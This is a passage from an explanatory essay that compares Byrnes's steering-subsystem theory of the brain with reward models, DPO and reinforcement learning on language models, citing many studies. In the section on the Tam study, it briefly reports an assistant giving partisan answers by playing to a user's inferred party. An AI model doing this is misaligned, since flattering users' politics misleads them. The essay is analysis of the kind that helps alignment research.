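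He also relies on *cortical uniformity*, the view that all regions of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm. A single learning algorithm with different inputs could learn vision in one place and language in another, whereas it's hard to see how uniform tissue could contain specialized inborn knowledge. But neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is, so the argument will mostly persuade people who already accept its premise.

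Another comment on the series suggested a milder alternative, in which the genome might preset a few of a predictor's connections and learning would improve them. Byrnes doubts that the human brain works this way, but says his conclusions would hold even if it did, because nearly all the information in an adult cortex would still come from learning. His reasoning works only if the inborn content is minor. If newborns already had a usable concept of a person or of harm at a predictable place in the cortex, inborn circuits could connect to it directly, and there would be much less need for Thought Assessors.

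### Evidence from mice, songbirds and flies

If the steering subsystem holds a long list of species-specific rules, it should need many specialized parts, while a general learner could manage with a few kinds of parts repeated many times. A 2023 mouse cell atlas by Langlieb, Chen, Macosko and colleagues is consistent with this. They sorted cells from across the brain into types by the genes active in each. Marblestone reports that a disproportionate number of the types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.

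However, the atlas catalogs the cells without showing what they compute. The same regions control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which might require many kinds of cells even if none of them trained the cortex.

Mice that have been isolated are unusually sociable for a while after they rejoin other mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the hypothalamus that are active during isolation and others that are active during the reunion. The need for company therefore seems to have dedicated circuitry there, as hunger does. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different group of hypothalamic neurons that combines an animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Neither finding shows that these circuits teach the cortex anything, or that a learned concept can trigger them.

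Songbirds provide the clearest evidence that the brain can compute a reward from an internal standard. A young bird memorizes an older tutor's song and then practices it thousands of times. Dopamine neurons, which carry reward-related signals in many animals, change their firing depending on whether a note comes out closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

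No outside event rewards the bird for a good note, so its own brain must evaluate the note. This evaluation changes with the social setting. Marblestone interprets the evaluator as something like a Thought Assessor. The recordings are compatible with that interpretation, but they don't show that the evaluator learned by forecasting a steering signal. Birds also have specialized circuits for song, which may not resemble anything that produces human motives.

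Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which sends its signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body and responds to its own combination of internal states and outside cues. This looks like a small version of what Byrnes proposes, in which many predictors each have a supervisor that sends a separate teaching signal. His proposal requires hundreds or thousands of predictors in people, and the fly's wiring can't confirm that number or the proposed location in the striatum.

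Marblestone is sympathetic to the theory but describes it as "far from validated in its details". The proposed anatomy of the Thought Assessors and the circuits behind specific social instincts are not worked out in enough detail for a decisive experiment. He expects testing them to take large brain-mapping projects, new research groups, and probably more than a few years.

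## What in language model training corresponds to the steering subsystem

If Byrnes is roughly right about the brain, his account suggests a hopeful argument about language models. Inborn circuits reward people for some thoughts and actions, and most people grow up reasonably kind. A reward model also rewards its learner, so perhaps it can make a language model kind. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

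1. In the brain, the steering subsystem is the source of motivation.
2. The reward model holds the same place relative to the policy.
3. A signal in that place shapes both learners in the same way.
4. This still holds as the learner grows more capable.
5. So a reward model can do for a language model what innate social drives do for people.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. A reward model might have the same place in training as the steering subsystem has in the brain and still shape the policy differently, because the policy has already learned from human text and a newborn's cortex hasn't. A signal that works on a weak learner might fail on one that can find the signal's flaws. And even if a reward model could do the job of a social drive, someone would still have to work out what it should reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which is about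 brain-like AI, Byrnes says that finding code that would lead to good prosocial motivations is an unsolved problem.

Premise 2 is about the reward model's role in training, regardless of what it rewards. Byrnes also thinks the steering subsystem could have different contents. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he sorts the possible contents into three categories. The first is whatever general intelligence requires, probably including curiosity early in training. The second is everything else in a typical person's steering subsystem, from love and guilt to the fear of spiders. The third is anything else a programmer might choose, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He puts "do whatever my human supervisor wants" in the third category and adds that nobody knows how to implement it. A reward model fitted to contractors' preferences looks like a rough attempt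 at something similar.

### "We are the innate reward system"

In 2023, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two researchers who expect AI to be fairly easy to control, published an essay that comes close to asserting premise 2. They argued that parents can influence a child's learning only from outside, through the child's senses. Parents set an example and give rewards and punishments, which work because of the child's evolved drives. Most people still turn out reasonably prosocial. Developers have a more direct method, since they choose the training signal. "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system," Pope and Belrose wrote. In their analogy, developers have the position of the child's brainstem.

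Byrnes replied that he had no idea how to interpret the sentence for a brain-like AI, and wasn't quite sure what it meant even for language models. He also disagreed about child-rearing. He credits evolution with the drives that make people want to fit in and treat others well, though parents can damage a child through neglect or isolation. To him, the idea that "we" shape children into kind adults sounds almost as absurd as the idea that we shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. He guessed that Pope and Belrose might regard a reward model as an approximation of innate drives, but he rejected that view because a reward model approximates adults' preferences.

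Belrose, speaking only for herself, answered that the sentence "just means we are directly updating the AI's neural circuitry" with an optimizer that has access to the whole network. She thought this would apply to a very wide range of systems, probably including Byrnes's brain-like AI.

Her answer makes the sentence true but too broad to support premise 2. Developers also update the network directly during pretraining, when there is no reward. If updating the network directly is enough to make them the innate reward system, they already were before anyone had compared two answers. The steering subsystem sends signals, but learning rules specified by the genome change the cortex's connections. The developers in Belrose's argument therefore do the work of both the genome and the steering subsystem. That may be a good reason to expect them to have a lot of control, but it doesn't identify a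 part of training that corresponds to the hypothalamus.

A commenter in the wider debate instead compared developers with evolution. Developers can choose what a model experiences and how much reward follows each action. Evolution could not control these for each person, so it selected among simple reward circuits that a genome could build.

Seth Herd, who spent many years modeling how brain systems work together to make decisions, uses "steering subsystem" more narrowly, for the parts of a mind that direct it toward goals. He wrote that human brains have them while language models and most reinforcement learners don't. He is less sure about critics, which are learned forecasts of future reward. He thinks a critic used only in training steers in a relatively weak sense, because it only extends the effect of reward on learning. The result is habit, as when he opens the fridge in passing although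 he isn't hungry. A critic steers in a stronger sense when the system uses it to compare predicted outcomes before acting, as the game-playing system AlphaZero does when it looks a few moves ahead. Herd's strongest kind of steering involves choosing an explicit goal and planning backward from it.

Herd places the training of ChatGPT "firmly in the critic family", which he would count as the weak kind of steering subsystem. But he defines the term differently from Byrnes. He assigns the brain's critic to the amygdala and nearby areas, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning subsystem. Herd asks what guides a system while it acts, and by that standard a language model following a written plan toward a goal in its prompt is steered more by the prompt than by the reward model that trained it. Premise 2 is about where the training signal comes from, so Herd's point limits what the premise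 could show but doesn't refute it.

### Testing the candidates

In Byrnes's model, three features make the steering subsystem a supervisor. It produces the training signal itself, without being given correct answers to copy during a person's life. It is separate from the learner, and the learner's training leaves it almost unchanged. Several parts of language model training have some of these features.

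| Candidate | Originates the signal? | Separate from the policy? | Fixed while the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Yes, under the developer's instructions | Yes | Yes, once their choices are on record |
| InstructGPT's reward model | No, it learned from the raters | Yes | Yes |
| InstructGPT's value function | No, it forecasts the scores | Yes, as a network | No |
| Verifier, such as a unit test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
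| Written specification | It sets the standard but gives no score | Yes | The text is, but its interpreter may not be |

One way to tell an origin from a forecast is to ask whether anything would repair it if it were corrupted. Byrnes uses AlphaZero as an example of how much depends on a reward function. It gets better and better at winning when the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swaps the two numbers, it gets better at losing instead, and nothing in the training undoes the swap.

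The same thing would happen with a reward model during a single training run. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the ideal policy wrote answer A, which had the lowest reward, 32 percent of the time. If every score had the opposite sign, the ideal policy would write A 81 percent of the time, and training would continue normally.

If a value function were corrupted, its forecasts would disagree with the scores, and training would correct them. InstructGPT's value function began as a copy of the reward model, but training corrected only the copy, so only the original was a supervisor. Whether a network is a supervisor therefore depends on how training uses it rather than on its contents. Byrnes suggests that readers who know reinforcement learning think of Thought Assessors as the components of a value function with many dimensions, so the value function in language model training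 corresponds to the assessor for valence. Many recent systems train without a value function, which would be odd if it were the source of the training signal.

The verifier is the best structural match for the steering subsystem. A unit test runs the program and returns a result, much as an inborn circuit responds to sugar on the tongue. It doesn't have to predict anyone's opinion. Someone had to write the test, just as evolution had to produce the circuit. But the argument's conclusion is about kindness, which no unit test can check. To judge qualities like that, developers have to use learned graders or people, which match the steering subsystem less well.

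A written specification, such as Anthropic's constitution, is more like the genome than the steering subsystem. The genome specifies the steering circuits but doesn't compute reward, and a specification can't score an answer until something interprets it. One reader of Byrnes's work on reward functions thinks the analogy between brains and language models is "pretty strong", and describes the current reward as a specification that another language model interprets. But the genome's instructions build circuits as the brain grows, whereas the grading model learned what "kindness" means from text. DeepSeek-V4's training is even less like the brain on tasks that are hard to verify, because the policy grades its own answers. The grader is then part of the learner and changes during training.

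The human raters supply the preferences, but they aren't present when the policy learns from them. If the raters had reversed all their choices beforehand, the reward model would have learned the reversed preferences and passed them on to the policy. If only the reward model were reversed, new comparisons from the raters would reveal the error, and refitting the model would fix it. The reward model's preferences therefore come from the raters, whose own preferences, on Byrnes's account, trace back to their steering subsystems.

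None of the candidates matches everything the steering subsystem does. Marblestone, in Asterisk, compares the subsystem's supervision signals to AI reward functions but says the brain's signals are much more diverse and elaborate. InstructGPT's reward model produces one number per answer, so it corresponds at most to the part of the steering subsystem that sets valence. The subsystem also releases hormones, sends separate teaching signals to different assessors, and produces some behavior without involving the cortex.

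The reward model's separateness from the policy is a closer match to the brain than it may seem. In both cases, something built to evaluate the learner produces the reward that a textbook would attribute to the outside world. Byrnes's friend Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist, dislikes the term "reinforcement learning" for the brain. As Byrnes summarizes it, one of Sennesh's complaints is that the term implies that reward is something in the environment, when the brain computes it from internal signals. Byrnes keeps the term because AI researchers would use it for any such algorithm they found on GitHub. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), Nathan Lambert similarly describes the reward model as taking the environment's role in standard reinforcement learning, except that developers train it on human preferences.

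### The reward model as a Thought Assessor

Lambert also calls reward models proxy objectives, which means they stand in for something else. Byrnes defines a Thought Assessor as a learned predictor supervised by a signal from the steering subsystem. A reward model is also a learned predictor, but it is supervised by human raters' choices. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. Training estimates these strengths from the choices.

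This suggests a rival mapping, in which the raters are the steering subsystem, the reward model is a Thought Assessor, and the policy corresponds to the part of the cortex that produces thoughts. This mapping is an inference from the two definitions, and Byrnes, Pope and Belrose don't propose it in their exchange.

Both predictors are also learned networks that connect open-ended content to a mechanism that only handles numbers. An assessor turns a thought into a number that inborn circuits can use, and the reward model turns an answer, such as one about how to calm down before a presentation, into a score that PPO can use.

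Some models related to the reward model fit the definition even better. An *outcome reward model*, which grew out of work on grade-school math problems, estimates at every token how likely a solution is to end in a correct answer. In the version that Lambert treats as standard, every token of a correct solution is labeled 1 in training, and every token of an incorrect one is labeled 0. The network thus learns to predict a result that comes only at the end, much as the golfer's brain learns to flinch before the ball lands. A *process reward model* is trained with a separate label for each step of the reasoning. The label depends on whether that step is correct, even if the solution never reaches the right answer, so what this kind of model does is closer to grading than to forecasting.

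The reward model is an imperfect match for a Thought Assessor, though. A Thought Assessor receives the cortex's internal activity, including thoughts that never lead to action, while InstructGPT's reward model received only the prompt and the finished answer.

Assessors also keep learning, as Byrnes's did at the first bite of cake, but InstructGPT's reward model stayed fixed throughout the policy's training. In Byrnes's terms, the whole run took place in defer-to-predictor mode, because every score was a prediction of what a person would prefer and no contractor replaced the bad ones.

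The raters also don't match the steering subsystem well. A reader of Byrnes's series pointed out that the signals thought assessors learn to predict can't depend on complex learned concepts, because the genome must be able to build the circuits that produce those signals. A rater who judges one answer more helpful than another uses concepts learned over a lifetime.

Evolution also shaped the steering subsystem, so someone who accepts premise 2 could fairly reply that a history of being fitted to something else shouldn't disqualify the reward model. But the two histories differ. Evolution kept circuits if the animals that had them left more descendants, without ever supplying the right reward for a particular situation. OpenAI's reward model was trained to match particular people's judgments on a few hundred thousand comparisons. Those judgments counted as the right answers, so the model is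 wrong whenever it disagrees with them. A person's hunger isn't supposed to predict any comparable set of judgments.

The reward model is therefore a supervisor within a training run and a predictor over the longer cycle in which a laboratory collects comparisons and fits new reward models. The brain divides these jobs between two systems that work at the same time, so an inborn circuit can correct an assessor within a fraction of a second. A fixed reward model can't be corrected until people compare more answers.

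This is a problem for the step from premise 1 to premise 2. In premise 1, the steering subsystem is the source of motivation because a chain of reasons for wanting something has to end somewhere, and it ends there. The reward model gives the policy its score directly, but the chain continues past it to the contractors, their instructions and the people who wrote those instructions. Premise 2 is true if "the same place" means where a score enters the learner, but false if it means where values originate.

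### Preferences without a separate supervisor

Training can even omit the step where the score enters. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the same kind of human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

The method starts from the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results. Solving that formula for the reward gives

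$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

For every reward function, then, there is an ideal policy, and the reward can be recovered from that policy's probabilities. The only obstacle is $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer and far too long to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels:

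$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

Every term on the right except the constant $\beta$ is a probability that one of the two language models can compute. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this expression for the answer the person chose, as in fitting a reward model, but it updates the policy instead.

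In the panicking speaker example, with $\beta$ set to 1, the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives the warm answer a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the warm answer and halves that of the blunt one, the odds in favor of the warm answer rise fourfold, the formula gives 80 percent, and the loss drops to 0.22. The separate reward model in the earlier example scored the two answers 1.2 apart. An ideal policy trained on those scores would raise the odds by a factor of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. DPO makes the same sort of change to the odds without computing the scores first.

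One can still calculate a reward from a policy trained this way, but it only measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. This reward changes with every update, and nothing can corrupt it without changing the policy itself. The frozen starting model and a file of recorded choices stay outside the learner. Like a supervisor, the choices are the source of the training signal and don't change during training, but they can't evaluate an answer that isn't in the file.

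The main thing a separate reward model adds is the ability to score new answers during training. In InstructGPT's training, the policy kept writing new answers and the reward model scored each one, whereas DPO in its basic form learns only from answers that someone has already compared. The two methods have the same ideal solution if the reward model can represent the preferences exactly and the comparisons cover all the answers that matter. Real comparisons never do, so the results can differ, especially for answers unlike any in the dataset.

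The brain has no dataset of completed comparisons to learn from, so the steering subsystem has to help set the valence of a new thought within a fraction of a second, even if nobody has had that thought before. A reward model does something similar when it scores new answers. This similarity is a better reason to compare the two than the fact that both output a number called reward.

DPO also fits Belrose's interpretation better than conventional RLHF does, because people's choices change the policy's weights without a separate reward model in between. This weakens premise 2 as support for the argument about kindness. If the same preferences can make a language model considerate with or without a separate reward model, then the reward model's resemblance to the steering subsystem can't be the main reason the language model is considerate. The preferences are a better explanation, and they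 came from people who already had both subsystems.

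## A cortex that starts blank and a policy that starts as an imitator

Premise 3 is that a training signal shapes a brain and a language model in the same way, even though only the language model learns from human text before the signal first reaches it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that reward explains nearly everything a brain does competently, but only a small part of what a language model does competently.

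### How a prediction becomes an action

Suppose the next letter in a training text is "a". Pretraining raises the model's probability of "a" in that context. The model later writes from the same probabilities, so it is more likely to write "a" there because a person once did. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". It happens without reward, and nothing in the process corresponds to wanting to imitate.

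The cortex also learns by prediction, but someone who listens to a conversation learns to predict sounds, while speaking requires commands to the larynx. There is no simple way to convert the predictions into those commands, and the listener still needs a reason to speak.

In Byrnes's example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. You would learn the same facts about skateboards either way. Next-token training raises the probability of whatever token came next, no matter who wrote it, so it has no step where admiration could make this difference.

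Byrnes says that when a language model writes one step of a clever plan, 99 percent of the reason is that people would write it in similar circumstances. A brain-like AGI, in his account, would take the same step because it belonged to a plan that past and present rewards had made attractive.

Byrnes concedes that language models don't always generalize as people do, that users can trick them into behavior few humans would show, and that much of the training text is fiction or raw data rather than a record of how people act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher even more pessimistic than Byrnes, wrote a 2023 essay titled "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators". Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky relies too much on the human case, in which a person can expect something and then decide separately what to do about it. A pretrained model makes no separate decision, because its prediction is also its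 output.

### A guess about a hard proof

To explain the 99 percent, Byrnes imagines asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof and estimates its chance of success after each stage of training. He calls the example somewhat made up and the figures a guess.

| Stage completed | Chance of a correct proof | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | $10^{-50}$ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | $10^{47}$ |
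| RLHF or AI feedback | 1% | 10 |
| Verifiable rewards | 30% | 30 |

Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten between the first row and the last, or about 95 percent, so the example doesn't quite match his headline number.

Pretraining's share also depends heavily on the starting figure. A network that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would write any given string of ten tokens with a probability of $10^{-50}$, and a hard proof is much longer than ten tokens. Many wordings would count as correct, but the realistic starting figure is probably still far lower. Pretraining's share would then be closer to 100 percent, and much of it would come from learning to write English at all.

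On an ordinary scale, however, the same figures show verifiable rewards adding 29 of the final 30 percentage points, and a mathematician who needs the proof would care most about those. Counting factors of ten is a reasonable way to investigate where a behavior came from, which is Byrnes's question, but it is a poor measure of how much reinforcement learning changes what the finished system usually does.

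### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

For real numbers on the last step, Byrnes refers to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, though he isn't sure how much to trust them. They compared pretrained models with versions of the same models that had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their measure was *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

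$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that finds Byrnes's proof once in 1,000 attempts would find it within 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. A randomly initialized network would not find it in any feasible number of attempts. Pass@k can therefore distinguish a rare ability from one that is effectively absent.

The models trained with rewards did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. At 128 attempts on the Minerva benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its reward-trained counterpart. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass every unit test by luck.

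A model can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem, so the researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On a grade-school problem set, the pretrained model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also found that the pretrained model gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training on the outputs of a stronger model extended the range of problems a model could solve.

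*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test with the same result. The experimenters picked 29 grade-school problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper also found that longer training produced a modest real gain in reasoning and a much larger gain from better formatting.

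These results fit the reweighting formula, in which the reward multiplies probabilities that already exist. But the changes are more specific than a general preference for likely answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised its success rate on a single attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, raised the original model's success rate to 18.4 percent.

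Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, brought its success rate to 13.2 percent. The later substitutions contributed more. With the same opening but the original model's own top choice at the points of disagreement, the success rate was only 14.7 percent, so the particular tokens mattered. Each substituted token also became part of the text that the original model continued from, and the answers grew to nearly twice their former length. Training with a reward can therefore change the direction of a whole argument even when the pretrained model chooses 96 percent of the tokens.

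### When a reward can build something new

The main objection to Yue and colleagues is that they tested models on mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by controlling all of their models' training data. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems within the original range. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20 operations.

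They also varied how much of the pretraining text consisted of a second kind of story problem. When the share was zero or 0.1 percent, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to these problems. At 1 percent, the transfer succeeded even on the longest ones.

An experiment by Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows more clearly why some exposure is necessary. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 52841 becomes 28415. The other adds three to the first digit, so 28415 becomes 58415. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both kinds, and the reward arrives only if every step is right. Qu gave small language models different amounts of supervised training and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B:

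| Supervised training | One attempt, before and after rewards | 64 attempts, before and after rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

In the first row, the model could carry out each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it never received a reward to learn from. In the second row, it sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning did more than make easy answers more frequent, because it greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts.

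A second model, Gemma-3-1B, was an apparent exception to the pattern. It solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning but reached 47.6 percent afterward. Qu found in the training logs that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once. Those few successes seem to have been enough for learning to start.

Researchers still disagree about how far such gains extend. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 percent. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that models trained on a number puzzle solved puzzles whose solutions had structures absent from training. But *OMEGA* (2025) reports that gains on separate mathematical skills often didn't carry over to problems that combined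 them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

Reinforcement learning can produce combinations that the pretrained model almost never wrote, provided that some early attempts succeed. The strong claim that it only reveals finished abilities is therefore wrong, at least in these small, controlled settings. Byrnes's weaker claim, that reinforcement learning can find a good answer mostly because of pretraining, fits all of these experiments.

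### How much of the network changes

Byrnes also argues that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights much less than pretraining does. He notes that RLHF uses far less computation and often has a KL penalty. He thinks training with verifiable rewards uses most of its computation to generate answers and makes relatively few updates.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the parameters were effectively unchanged, whether the models were trained on verifiable rewards or with DPO and other preference methods. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning without any demonstrations, 86 percent were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.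 For two of the methods, the researchers repeated the training but updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, and the resulting models did as well as the originals or better.

Part of this effect comes from rounding. Most of these models store each weight in a 16-bit format that can't record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, so a weight of 0.5 stays at 0.5 unless an update moves it by about 0.002. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a finding that no weights stay unchanged when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only makes an existing pattern more visible, since reinforcement learning favors changing certain weights anyway.

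The number of changed weights would be a poor measure of how much the model's behavior changed, even without the rounding problem. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained 13 numbers in a model with about 8 billion parameters and reached 91 percent on a standard set of grade-school math problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

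The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, too few to hold instructions for arithmetic, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. This is stronger evidence for Byrnes's view than the count of unchanged weights, though it concerns fairly easy problems. It also shows that a tiny adjustment can have a large effect when the network already has the relevant knowledge.

### Whether preference training removes old traits

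The experiments so far mostly concern mathematics, where the reward favors correct answers. Preference training also has to suppress some of what a pretrained model would write, and it could do this either by removing the model's ability to write it or by making the model less likely to do so.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared political partisanship in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and the released assistant. Given the words "Medicare for All would", the pretrained model continued with "be a disaster for the American people", while the assistant described the policy neutrally.

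Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the assistant's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. On 84 prompts, the pretrained model's positions along this direction spanned 1.75, and the assistant's spanned about 0.40. Five internal features that respond to partisan talking points were sometimes active in the pretrained model but never in the assistant. But the direction was still there, and pushing the assistant's activity along it made the answers partisan again. The answers could also become partisan if the assistant inferred a user's party and played to it. Tam concludes that RLHF disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it.

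The assistant had also learned to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate RLHF. Tam fitted the direction to the assistant and acknowledges that the pretrained model's scores along it may not measure partisanship. Politics may also be a special case, because a model can't summarize an argument fairly unless it still knows what each side says. Still, the result is what one would expect if rewards mainly select among behaviors the model learned in pretraining. The less rewarded behaviors become rare, but a different prompt can bring them back.

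### What infants learn without reward

The contrast with the brain may also be overstated because people, too, learn a great deal without reward. One reader of Byrnes's post gave the example of *object permanence*, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Infants usually show it at around 8 to 12 months, and its usefulness doesn't seem to be why they learn it. The reader suggested that children absorb it from a culture that takes it for granted, and that they might absorb kindness in the same way.

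Byrnes doubted that culture teaches object permanence, partly because one study found signs of it in chicks that had never met another animal. His main reply was that kindness differs from object permanence because people in every culture know they could be cruel instead. He argued that something therefore has to make one option more appealing. The reader largely accepted this, but still wondered whether early imitation might shape the social drives themselves.

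The reply works for motives, but the objection shows a problem with how Byrnes states the contrast. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that reward entirely determines the competent behavior of brains. On his own account, though, the cortex learns its world model from prediction errors, and competence depends on that model. When he phones the bakery, reward explains why he wants the cake, but not most of what he knows about telephones, bakeries and Swedish. Brains and language models both get most of their knowledge from prediction, but in a language model, prediction also produces a tendency to act.

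### As reinforcement learning takes more computation

Byrnes says that his rule of thumb could stop being true if training with verifiable rewards grows enough. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he still says that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining, and cites several 2025 papers, including the one by Yue and colleagues. A reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, as it has since DeepSeek's R1, so results from older models may soon be out of date.

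One of the papers on Byrnes's list, by Karan and Du, already looks weaker. They reported in 2025 that a sampling method that favors a pretrained model's likelier answers, with no further training, came close to reinforcement learning on a common mathematics benchmark. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried the method on three models, it scored roughly 10 points below reinforcement learning on that benchmark and gave no consistent gain on harder competition problems.

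There is also some evidence that the effects of reinforcement learning accumulate. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the share of changed weights grows as training continues. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing new problems as the model improves, so that it always trains at the edge of what it can do. If that worked for many rounds, each round would start from behavior that earlier rewards had built, and the original human text would matter less and less.

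Byrnes expects the same in the long run. He imagines millions of language models working in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new science, they would need a process for deciding which ideas to keep. He argues that this process would have to depend on whether the ideas achieved something, and that it would gradually dilute the influence of pretraining. He doesn't think present language models could do this at all.

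The experiments on what reinforcement learning adds used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't establish how far the largest systems have moved in this direction. They do suggest checking whether a trained model solves problems that its pretrained version could not solve in any realistic number of attempts.

### Selecting behavior and starting it

A pretrained language model that never receives a reward can still write essays and solve some competition problems. By contrast, on Byrnes's account, a cortex without a steering subsystem to supply reward would keep learning to predict its inputs but would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

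Both rewards select among behaviors, since any reinforcement learner has to do something before it can be rewarded. The two systems differ in where the candidate behaviors come from. A person may get the idea of skateboarding by watching someone, but they act on it only if the idea has enough valence, and valence traces back to inborn circuits. A policy's candidates come from human text and are already tendencies to act when the first score arrives.

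Premise 3 is therefore false as stated for language models whose behavior still comes mainly from human text. The brain's steering signal and the reward model's signal both make rewarded behavior more common, but only the brain's signal also creates wants. This is a difference of degree, which more reinforcement learning could shrink. For now, a considerate chatbot is weak evidence that a reward model could produce consideration in a learner that has never read human writing.

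## What each supervisor understands and what it can see

Premise 3 also depends on the supervisors. To reward honesty, a supervisor needs a way to represent honesty and evidence about whether the learner is being honest. The steering subsystem has no concept of honesty, but it receives forecasts computed from the learner's thoughts. A typical reward model has the concept but receives only text.

### Concepts from pretraining

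A reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model, so it can represent debts, apologies and embarrassment before it processes any comparisons. It mainly has to learn from the comparisons how much people value such things. In the example of the panicking speaker, it can learn fairly quickly that contractors prefer the warm answer, because it learned to distinguish warm writing from blunt writing during pretraining. A network with random weights would also have to learn English from the same comparisons.

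A reward model lets developers reward qualities that no inborn circuit could detect. It can score how considerate an answer is even if the situation never came up in the comparisons it was trained on. The steering subsystem can respond to considerateness only after Thought Assessors have learned to connect that concept to inborn signals.

The reward model and the policy learned their concepts from similar text, often the same text, so they can share errors. Suppose pretraining taught both that bereaved people want cheerful advice. The policy would tend to write such advice, and the reward model would tend to score it highly. Contractors could correct the error, but only if their comparisons included enough answers to bereaved people.

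### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for leanings of this sort in ten publicly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary had about 256,000 tokens for models based on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those based on Meta's Llama 3.

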